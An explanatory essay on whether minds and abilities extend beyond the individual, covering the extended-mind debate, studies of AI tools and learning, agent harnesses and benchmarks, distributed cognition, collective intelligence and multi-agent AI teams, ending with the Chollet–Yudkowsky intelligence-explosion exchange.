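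### The mathematician's pencil

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind of concluding that a tool is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. They open the paper by joking that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. A nerve that makes a muscle contract interacts closely with the muscle but is not part of it.

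The accusation is fair against anyone who relies on close interaction alone, but Clark and Chalmers also rely on what the notebook does. Adams and Aizawa object that by Clark's standards even a rock could become part of someone's memory if its owner kept it handy and trusted it. But Otto could not learn where the museum is from a blank rock, so the rock would not function as a memory.

Adams and Aizawa therefore need to explain what the brain has that a notebook lacks. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they say that their opponents have neglected the question of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa suggest that thinking must involve symbols whose content does not come from convention. The word "museum" means museum because English speakers use it that way, but nobody agreed on what a pattern of nerve activity should mean. In Tetris, they say, the shapes on the screen are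 the blocks themselves, not representations of them. A player who presses the button turns a block, whereas a player who imagines the turn uses a representation of the block.

Clark answered that people can also think with conventional symbols in the head. Someone may solve a problem about sets by picturing overlapping circles, and the overlap has its meaning only by convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that this convention governs circles on paper, and that the mental picture may get its meaning in another way. People could not picture a car before anyone invented cars, but that doesn't make the picture's content conventional.

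Even if Adams and Aizawa are right about the circles, their condition does not clearly exclude Otto's notebook. They require only that a cognitive process *involve* some non-conventional content. The process said to be cognitive runs from Otto's wish to see the exhibition, through the notebook, to his walk. It involves such content because part of it takes place in his brain, even though the notebook has none. To exclude the notebook, they need their other argument, that brains work on different principles from notebooks, cameras and DVD players. They regard this as an empirical finding that new evidence could overturn, and they admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

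Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a more moderate alternative, which he calls embedded cognition. He accepts that people depend on their surroundings far more than psychologists used to think, but he places all the thinking in the person. For example, if you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in a room, you can just look for something that moves. You don't need a detailed mental picture of the friend or the room. Rupert points out that the German economy of the 1920s was not part of the invasion of Poland, even though it may be impossible to understand the invasion without knowing about that economy.

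Rupert also argues that notes and memories are too different for a science of memory to treat them as one kind of thing. People in conversation constantly keep track of what everyone has said, but a person who tried to do this on paper would keep the others waiting while they wrote and turned pages. He also raises a dilemma about whether Otto must have consciously accepted an entry for it to count as a belief. If not, Otto would seem to believe every number in a telephone directory that he trusts and keeps to hand. If so, a conscious mind inside Otto has the final say over what he believes, and it becomes natural to say that this mind uses a notebook.

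Wilson and Clark defend the wider view with examples from biology and computing. Part of corals' physiology takes place outside their bodies, in the reef they build, and biologists have made similar claims about termite mounds and mole cricket burrows. A computation can also be spread across a network of machines. They conclude that the skin is an arbitrary boundary for studying some processes, possibly including thinking. They also classify extensions by how durable and reliable they are, so a guidebook that a tourist opens once may count for less than Otto's notebook.

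These examples contradict the claim that the boundary of an organism must also be the boundary of every process in it. They don't refute Rupert, who can accept the coral example and still say that human memory works differently. His view requires less change to ordinary ways of speaking, while Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's daily life more simply. Both sides predict that Otto will get lost if he loses his notebook, so observing this would not show which side is right.

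### Taking the tool away

Psychologists can measure how well people perform with a tool and then without it. The competing views differ on which improvement counts as amplification, the one seen with the tool or the one that remains after its removal.

| View | What counts as amplification |
|---|---|
| Individualism about ability | The person does better once the tool is gone |
| Engelbart | The person and the tool together do better than the person alone |
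| Clark and Chalmers | The same, and it is the person's own mind that improves if the tool is as reliable and trusted as Otto's notebook |
| Rupert | A better tool improves results, but the mind improves only if something changes inside the person |

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such a test at a Turkish secondary school in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, some pupils had only their books and notes, some also had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, and others had a tutor version of the chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with solutions and common mistakes, and it was told to give hints without giving away answers.

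| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | **48% higher** | **17% lower** |
| Tutor version | **127% higher** | No significant difference |

By Engelbart's standard, both versions amplified the pupils' intelligence during practice, but neither did by the standard of individualism about ability. By the individualist standard, the plain chatbot reduced it. Many pupils asked the chatbot for the answers. They didn't notice the harm and thought they had done about as well in the exam as everybody else.

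Clark and Chalmers need not accept that the exam revealed what was in the pupils' minds all along, but they could not treat the plain chatbot like Otto's notebook. The pupils had it for a few sessions, and it solved the problems correctly only about half the time, so trusting it automatically would have been unwise. Clark and Chalmers's view would apply better to pupils who had relied on an accurate chatbot for years. For those pupils, an exam without it might be a little like a test taken while drunk. Teachers would still want to know the result, since a pupil who cannot solve a problem alone may not be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

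Later studies suggest that the effect on unassisted performance depends heavily on how people use the tool. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in a Harvard physics course of 194 students. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and usually in less time. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully and given it worked solutions. This counts as amplification even by the strictest standard in the table, for as long as the students remember what they learned.

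Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin got the opposite result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then quizzed them without AI. Those who used an AI assistant for the tasks scored 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for those who did not. The AI users also saved very little time. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the quiz than those who let it do the work.

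Skills that people already have may fade too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas. Without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors had come to need their tool more than before, and in that respect they had become more like Otto.

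### Better than either alone

A tool that leaves no lasting benefit may still be worth having if it is always there. But in that case one should compare the person and the tool together with the tool alone as well as with the person alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone did this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Two of the tasks show why it matters which comparison one makes:

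| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | **73%** | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | **90%** |

In both tasks, people did better with AI than without it, but on the hotel reviews the AI alone did better still. Across all the experiments, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Presumably people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

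Engelbart would count both rows as amplification, because he compared the system only with an unaided human. But he also attributed intelligence to "synergism", which he defined, using a dictionary, as things working together to produce a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Percentages of correct answers can't be added like that, but the result for birds comes closer to what he had in mind, because people and the AI must have made different mistakes and each could correct some of the other's.

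Andrew Bean and colleagues found a far worse combination of person and tool in a medical study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Some of the models' users left out important symptoms, and some did not act on a correct suggestion.

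These people had the artifact but lacked the method and training that Engelbart rightly included in his unit. The result may also overstate the problem, since the participants were acting out written cases and had not been trained to describe symptoms. Today's models are much better than those in the study, and their questions may be more useful. But as a model improves, it also outperforms its user on more tasks. If the pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found continues, a person is most likely to make the combination worse than the model alone on those tasks, unless people learn when to leave the decision to the model.

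### One model, several scores

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent that can do a job, developers add software that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This software is often called a scaffold or harness. We can therefore ask how much a model's score depends on its scaffold, just as psychologists ask how much a pupil's score depends on the pupil's equipment.

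Factual questions are a simple case. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects. Google reported in November 2025 that its model Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.5 per cent correctly without tools and 45.8 per cent when it could search the web and run programs. In February 2026, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were about 40 and 53 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues, who object to search, would measure the model by the lower figure, while Burnell and colleagues, who test whole systems, would use the higher.

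The harness can matter even more when a model has to carry out a long task. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from the paper's own code and data, which often means installing old software and working out why it fails. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, compared several of Anthropic's Claude models in two harnesses, the benchmark's own CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code:

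| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | **51%** | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | **78%** |

Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with CORE-Agent and 78 per cent with Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95 per cent when Kapoor corrected errors in the automatic grading. Opus 4.1 went from first of the three models with CORE-Agent to last with Claude Code. With only 45 tasks, a gap of nine points is four tasks and could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain from the change of harness was 16 tasks. Someone who had seen only the CORE-Agent scores might have concluded that Anthropic's newest model was the least capable of the three.

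Perhaps Opus 4.5 did so well with Claude Code because Anthropic makes both and could train the model to work with that kind of software. In that case the gain comes from combining the model with the software, much as a typist's speed depends on using the keyboard layout she learned. That explanation would also fit Engelbart's unit, in which the human is trained to use the artifacts.

A harness can also improve while the model stays the same. In February 2026 the software company LangChain reported that its coding agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex throughout, had gone from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands. The developers made the agent check its work before finishing, told it what was in its working folders, and warned it when it kept editing the same file. They had studied its failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may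 not carry over to other work. Still, checking work before finishing is the sort of method Engelbart wanted to teach people.

Other measurements show little effect from changing the harness. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In February 2026 it compared its own fairly simple harnesses with Claude Code (running Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5). Neither commercial product did significantly better. A good harness apparently helps a lot when the alternative hinders the model, but much less when the alternative already lets the model use its abilities. All these models have since been replaced, and the effect may be larger or smaller for their successors.

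The harness meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions more easily than a pupil's chatbot does. It is always present when the agent works, its contents are immediately available, and the model usually acts on what it receives. Clark and Chalmers could therefore say that the agent, harness included, became more capable when LangChain rewrote the software. Rupert could say that the same model was using better tools. An individualist about ability would want to test the model without any harness. A pupil without a phone can still read an exam question and write down an answer, but a model with no software around it cannot open a file or run a program, so it would score zero on CORE-Bench. Anyone who wants to measure a model's own ability at such work must first decide what minimum equipment to give it, just as Engelbart assumed an ordinary pencil when he compared it with one tied to a brick.

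## Is human intelligence a property of groups and cultures?

A mathematician writes with a pencil that somebody else designed, using numerals that other people taught her. Some psychologists and anthropologists conclude from facts like these that much of human intelligence belongs to groups, or to the cultures people grow up in. If they are right, individualism about ability is doubtful even for a person working without tools, because what she can do still depends on what others have taught her.

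### Fixing a ship's position

In the 1980s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigators of a US Navy helicopter carrier, and he described their work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When the ship was near land, they worked out its position every few minutes:

- A sailor on each side of the ship looks through a telescopic sight at a landmark and reads its bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
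- A recorder takes the bearings by telephone and writes them in a log.
- A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. If a lighthouse bears 40 degrees from the ship, the ship is somewhere on the line that runs from the lighthouse at 220 degrees.
- The ship is where the lines cross.

Two lines would be enough, but the team used three. Three lines usually form a small triangle instead of crossing at a single point, so a large triangle means somebody has probably made a mistake.

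The sailors at the sights take the bearings, and the plotter uses them to work out where the ship is. Hutchins concluded that the team, with its chart and instruments, does a calculation that no member does alone. He called this distributed cognition. The people who invented the methods did some of the work long before the voyage. For example, to find the ship's speed in knots, the plotter measures how many yards it has covered in three minutes and drops the last two zeros, so 1,200 yards means 12 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but the plotter can use it without knowing this.

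One trained sailor can carry out all these steps, and in open water, where there is more time, one sailor often did. Routine navigation therefore shows that a team can share out a calculation, but not that a team can do something beyond its members. A breakdown that Hutchins witnessed is better evidence for the stronger claim. As the ship was entering harbour its gyrocompass failed, and the sights then gave only a landmark's angle from the bow. The recorder and the plotter had to add up four numbers for each landmark:

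true bearing = angle from bow + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own metal, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north. Converting the bearings of three landmarks one by one takes nine additions. The ship's heading, deviation and variation are the same for all bearings taken at one moment, so a team that adds them together once needs only five. After dozens of bearings and much confusion, the two men settled into a division of labour that took advantage of this. According to Hutchins, nobody planned this arrangement. Each man adjusted to what the other had just done, and the team was using the efficient method before either of them had worked it out.

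Hutchins also criticised the computational theory of mind. Turing based his idealised machine on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper. In Hutchins's view, cognitive scientists then put this whole system, including the paper, inside the head, and credited the clerk's brain with what the clerk and the paper do together. Fodor is open to this criticism because he took for granted that the tape in his model is inside the thinker. The criticism doesn't refute him, since a brain might contain something like a tape, but it removes one reason to expect one.

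### Two explanations of human success

The navigators inherited their charts, compasses and rules of thumb from people they had never met. Researchers disagree about how much this inheritance explains why humans, unlike other apes, have spread across the planet.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave one answer in a 2010 paper on what John Tooby and Irven DeVore had called the cognitive niche. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations. People get round these defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect to invent traps, spears and ways of cooking. Pinker argues that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together, since someone who knows how to make a trap can teach a friend without losing the knowledge. But on his account, the knowledge they share comes from people who worked out how things behave.

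Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011 with the idea of the cultural niche. They agree that people are cleverer than other apes, but argue that no one is clever enough to invent in one lifetime what even a simple society needs to survive. People survive because they copy others and small improvements accumulate over generations, often without anyone understanding why they work.

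One of their examples is an isolated group of Inuit in north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of its older members, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows. They went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and they could relearn the skills. The survivors were presumably as intelligent as their parents, and they had good reason to want kayaks.

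Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* tells the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later made their own nardoo flour but apparently left out steps that make it safe, and they grew weaker however much they ate. Both died, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

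These cases show that clever people can fail to rediscover what their neighbours know. They are weaker evidence of how anyone first discovered it. Pinker could answer that some past cook noticed that badly prepared nardoo made people ill and reasoned about what to change. In his 2021 book *Rationality* he describes San hunters in southern Africa who infer from tracks what kind of animal passed and in what condition, and who argue about the evidence. Both sides accept that knowledge accumulates but disagree about how much the people who improved it had to understand.

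### A faster wheel

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. The fastest wheel is a compromise between these two effects.

Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel faster. The next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. In 14 chains of five people, the average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to about 146 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. Participants were also tested on predicting which of two wheels would be faster. Scores did not improve along the chain, so the fifth person had a faster wheel than the first without understanding it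 any better.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories dealt with only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to explore less and learn less about the other factor.

This is good evidence that technology *can* improve without understanding. But each chain had 25 attempts in total, and one person with 25 attempts might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show that improvement needed several people. The task also suited trial and error, because a bad arrangement wasted only a few seconds, whereas a bad kayak might drown its maker. The truth about real craftsmen may lie somewhere between the two theories. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood found that Hadza men in Tanzania understood some but not all of the mechanics of the bows they make.

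### Four cards

People in a group can argue as well as pass results along a chain. The standard puzzle for studying this is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

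David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the puzzle to 143 students in 1998. Of those who worked alone, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six.

Perhaps each successful group simply contained one student who knew the answer and convinced everyone else. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group has at least one such person is:

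Five members: 1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

Six members: 1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 43%

The groups did far better than that. Only 32 students worked alone, so the 9 per cent is a rough figure, but many other experiments have found about 10 per cent. Some groups also reached the right answer even though none of their members had given it beforehand.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results by proposing that reasoning evolved for arguing. In their view, people criticize other people's ideas much more carefully than their own, so reasoning works best when they disagree. A 2014 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues supports part of this. They showed people who were working alone a short argument against the answer they had given to a puzzle. Many switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. An individualist could also cite this result, since a person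 who read the argument in a book would benefit too, and would weigh it by herself.

The advantage depends on the problem having an answer that people can recognise once they hear the reasons. Groups can also do worse than their members. Hutchins ran computer simulations in which several simple networks interpreted the same ambiguous evidence. When the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they quickly converged on one interpretation and kept it even if the evidence favoured another. Groups whose networks first formed separate interpretations were better at keeping alternatives open.

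### An intelligence test for groups

Psychologists can look for a general factor in groups' scores on different tasks, as Spearman did with pupils' marks. Anita Woolley and colleagues did this in 2010 with 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores and helped to predict how well groups would do on a more complicated task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

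The surprising part was what *c* correlated with:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Unequal shares of the talking | −0.41 |

On these figures, giving everyone a turn to speak matters more than having clever members. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQs accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking had no effect. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six sets of data and found little support for a general factor.

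In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than how skilled they were. Woolley is one of the paper's authors, so the analysis isn't independent, but it uses far more data than the critics had. The existence of *c* now looks fairly well supported, though it is less certain that *c* is independent of members' intelligence, because studies differ so widely on how much that intelligence matters. Like *g*, *c* describes how scores vary across a population, so finding it doesn't show that a group has some quantity of intelligence beyond that of its members.

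### What the individual brings

An individualist about ability can accept most of this and still point out that growing up in a culture is not enough without the ability to learn from it. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a series of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68 per cent of the time. On social problems, which included copying a demonstrated solution, the children were right 74 per cent of the time and the apes only about half as often.

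Henrich uses this result to argue that people are especially gifted at learning from others. The result may partly reflect the fact that all the experimenters were human. But even if Henrich is right, each child has this gift individually, and a child without it would gain little from even the most advanced culture. The cultural niche therefore changes what individual ability consists of, but it isn't evidence that individuals have none.

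People who share a culture still differ. One pupil may learn algebra in half the time another takes with the same teacher and textbook. An individualist can say that culture explains why so many people can do algebra today, while ability explains which of them find it easy. This seems right, and it is compatible with the cultural niche. Suppose a person's capability is the area of a rectangle, with culture as the length and the individual's contribution as the width. It makes no sense to ask how much of one rectangle's area is due to its length. But if all the rectangles in a class have the same length, their areas differ only because their widths do. Tests of individual ability are informative about people who have had similar opportunities, but much less so about how much Oscar, say, would achieve in another century.

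Rupert, who places all of Otto's thinking inside Otto, also argued against group minds in papers published in 2005 and 2011. If we know what each sailor on the bridge believes and wants, and how marks and sounds pass between them, we can explain every movement of the ship. Saying that the *team* believes the ship is near the lighthouse explains nothing further, so Rupert sees no reason to attribute that belief to the team.

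A defender of group minds might answer that the same reasoning would rule out individual minds, since a complete account of a sailor's neurons would explain the sailor's every movement. Rupert can reply that psychologists have a successful science of individual beliefs and memories but nothing comparable for groups. Woolley's research may be the beginning of one, but a group can have a characteristic level of performance without having beliefs. The team on the carrier found an efficient method that nobody had planned, and the simplest description of what happened covers both men. That is a reason to treat the team as a unit when studying how well it performs, but not to conclude that it had a mind in addition to the sailors' own.

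### Socialised by text

The sociologist Harry Collins went further than Hutchins. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind* (Collins, Clark and Shrager, 2008), a debate among the three, he argued that the individual brain is "not the locus of intelligence". In his view, the connections within one brain continue, through sound and light, to all the brains it deals with, and the skull is at best a dotted line across the network. An artificial neural network that copied only what is inside the skull would therefore be like a child who had grown up without human company. Collins thought that no machine yet conceived could be brought up in a society, and that this was why none could hold a proper conversation.

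Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he could pass as one of them in a conversation-based test, although he had never done an experiment in the field. Colour-blind people could likewise pass as people who see colours. He inferred that fluency comes from living among speakers and depends very little on having a particular kind of body.

In a footnote Collins added that no amount of reading could produce such fluency. This was wrong, since language models become fluent in almost every technical field mainly by training on text. But that text came from the communities Collins had in mind, so he may still have been right that a machine has to be socialised, even though he was mistaken about how it could be done.

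Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans built on this dependence in a 2025 article in *Science*. They argued that people should think of large models as cultural and social technologies, and stop thinking of them as intelligent agents. Writing and printing let people use what others have learned. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about supplies and needs, though none of them knows it all. A large model, in their view, is the latest device of this kind, which summarises and rearranges an enormous amount of human writing. (Evans has since predicted, in Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that the next intelligence explosion will be social too, which recalls Heylighen's global brain.)

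The comparison explains why a model trained on text knows so much, but it is hard to see why a cultural technology could not also be an agent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Alpöge completed in November 2026 was not a summary of existing work. Farrell and colleagues could say that markets also arrive at prices nobody knew beforehand. But mathematicians do much the same when they combine what they have read into something new, and people call them intelligent for it. In terms of the dispute over human success, a language model is an extreme case of a cultural learner. Developers then add the other ingredient by letting it try millions of problems and learn from the results.

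### A debate inside one model

If reasoning developed as a social activity, a machine that learns to reason might come to imitate a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. They then used another language model to count four kinds of behaviour in each chain of reasoning: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

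After controlling for reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to question and answer itself, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. Both behaviours were more common on harder problems. To check the judge, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. This shows that the judge can estimate how many speakers took part in a real debate, but not that a chain of reasoning has more than one speaker.

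They also tried to change the amount of conversation. Inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in dialogue. They strengthened or suppressed this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One example is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
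|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Left alone | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | **54.8%** |

Strengthening the surprise pattern doubled the model's score and produced more questions, shifts and disagreements. This large gain may, however, have little to do with conversation. When the researchers strengthened a randomly chosen conversational pattern instead, the gain was only about 4 points more than from a random pattern of another kind. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and a person can benefit from saying "Oh, wait" while doing a crossword alone.

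Kim, Lai and colleagues found further evidence when they trained a small model, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. As the model improved, it questioned and contradicted itself more. A version first trained on written dialogues reached 38 per cent accuracy after 40 rounds, against 28 per cent for one first trained on monologues. A version without either kind of initial training eventually caught up, though for a second small model the gap grew.

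The study leaves open whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. The answer makes no difference to methodological solipsism, because a debate entirely within one system is as internal as any other computation. The study does support a modest version of Mercier and Sperber's idea, namely that the habits people use when arguing with each other, such as objecting and asking for reasons, also help a single thinker.

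### One agent or a team

Developers can also set up a real group by running several copies of a model that exchange messages. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that in 2025 a team of Claude models outperformed a single model by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's tests of complex searches. But the amount of text the models processed explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance, and teams process a lot of text. As with the chains of people and their 25 attempts at the wheel, a fair comparison has to give the individual the same resources as the group.

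Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made such a comparison and gave a mathematical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that members of a team pass on after reading C. Writing I for the amount of information that one thing carries about another:

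I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document it summarises, so an ideal reader of the document (C) will do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary (M). In the experiments, models answered questions that require linking several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens (pieces of words) to think with, single agents got 39.0 per cent right on average, and a pair of debating agents got 38.0. Teams had a clear lead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

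The inequality depends on two conditions that real cases often break. The first is that the model makes good use of all the information it is given. It may not, especially when there is a lot, and then a teammate's summary can help, as Tran and Kiela say. The second is that the team has no information beyond C. On Hutchins's carrier, the sailor on the left side could see landmarks that were invisible from the right, so no member had all of C.

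The kind of task matters at least as much. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and an equal computing budget. These are average results for some of the tasks:

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | **63%** | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | **35%** | 21% |
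| Office tasks | 63% | **66%** | 56% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | **57%** | 35% | 17% |

An analyst's question is easy to divide among agents, because one can read official filings while another reads the news. Making a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide, because it takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the blocks, and craft the wall. Teams assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, and today's would do better alone, so some of the gains from teamwork shown in the table may have disappeared.

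Even where a team does better than a single agent, running that agent several times may work better still. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better*, had models check bank credit memos against six requirements. A team of three agents, with two requirements each, caught more defects than one agent checking all six, but raised more false alarms. On two of the models, running the single agent three times and combining everything it flagged gave a better balance between defects caught and false alarms than the team did.

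Repetition has its own limit, because copies of a model share many of their mistakes. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half of its errors are shared by every copy, the error rate can't fall below 5 per cent however many copies vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this floor with the error rate of a single agent given unlimited time to think. If the agent's rate is 3 per cent, it will eventually be more accurate than any number of voting copies, but if it is 7 per cent, a large enough vote will be more accurate than the agent.

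Long tasks favour a division of labour for another reason. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a system that gave each step of a million-step task to a fresh agent and completed the task without an error, which no single agent had come close to doing.

A team's performance also depends on how its members treat one another. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together more efficiently when each uses the others like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, than when they are long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge.

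In November 2026, Martin and colleagues described the largest team so far in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In this team, which had somebody in charge, 1,000 copies of one model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. A smaller team had already done this in September. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the software the smaller team used, earlier attempts without it had failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

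The 1,000 agents had to organize their own work. The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) says that the lead agent spent the first ten minutes setting up shared tables of tasks, plans and finished work. These tables served much the same purpose as the chart and log on Hutchins's carrier. About 750 agents split the hardest part into 2,418 smaller problems, and the whole proof took 28.7 hours.

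The team had some help, including 47 proved results from the September project, and nobody reported how a single agent would have done. The team's members were all copies of one model, so none brought knowledge that the others lacked, as a human colleague might. Working together mostly saved time. A single copy would have needed up to about 3.3 years to work the same number of hours, and it would still have needed a written record, because no model could keep 2,418 unfinished problems in view at once.

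## Would an intelligence explosion still be possible if minds are not self-contained?

The thousand copies of Claude that proved Fermat's Last Theorem needed shared records, a proof checker and the results of an earlier project, much as a human research team would have. Some critics of the intelligence explosion believe that every thinker depends on such help, and therefore that no machine could make itself vastly more intelligent. Others accept this dependence but still expect an explosion, in a group instead of a single mind.

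### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He objected to the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without changing its situation. In his view, a mind is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and science. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the factory.

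Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He began by denying that he held the view it attacked. It made no difference to him whether one imagined "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as the whole pursued goals coherently. He also knew of no leading writer on the subject who thought that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. If he was right about this, the two men disagreed mainly about how much a mind needs from its surroundings and how long it takes to get it.

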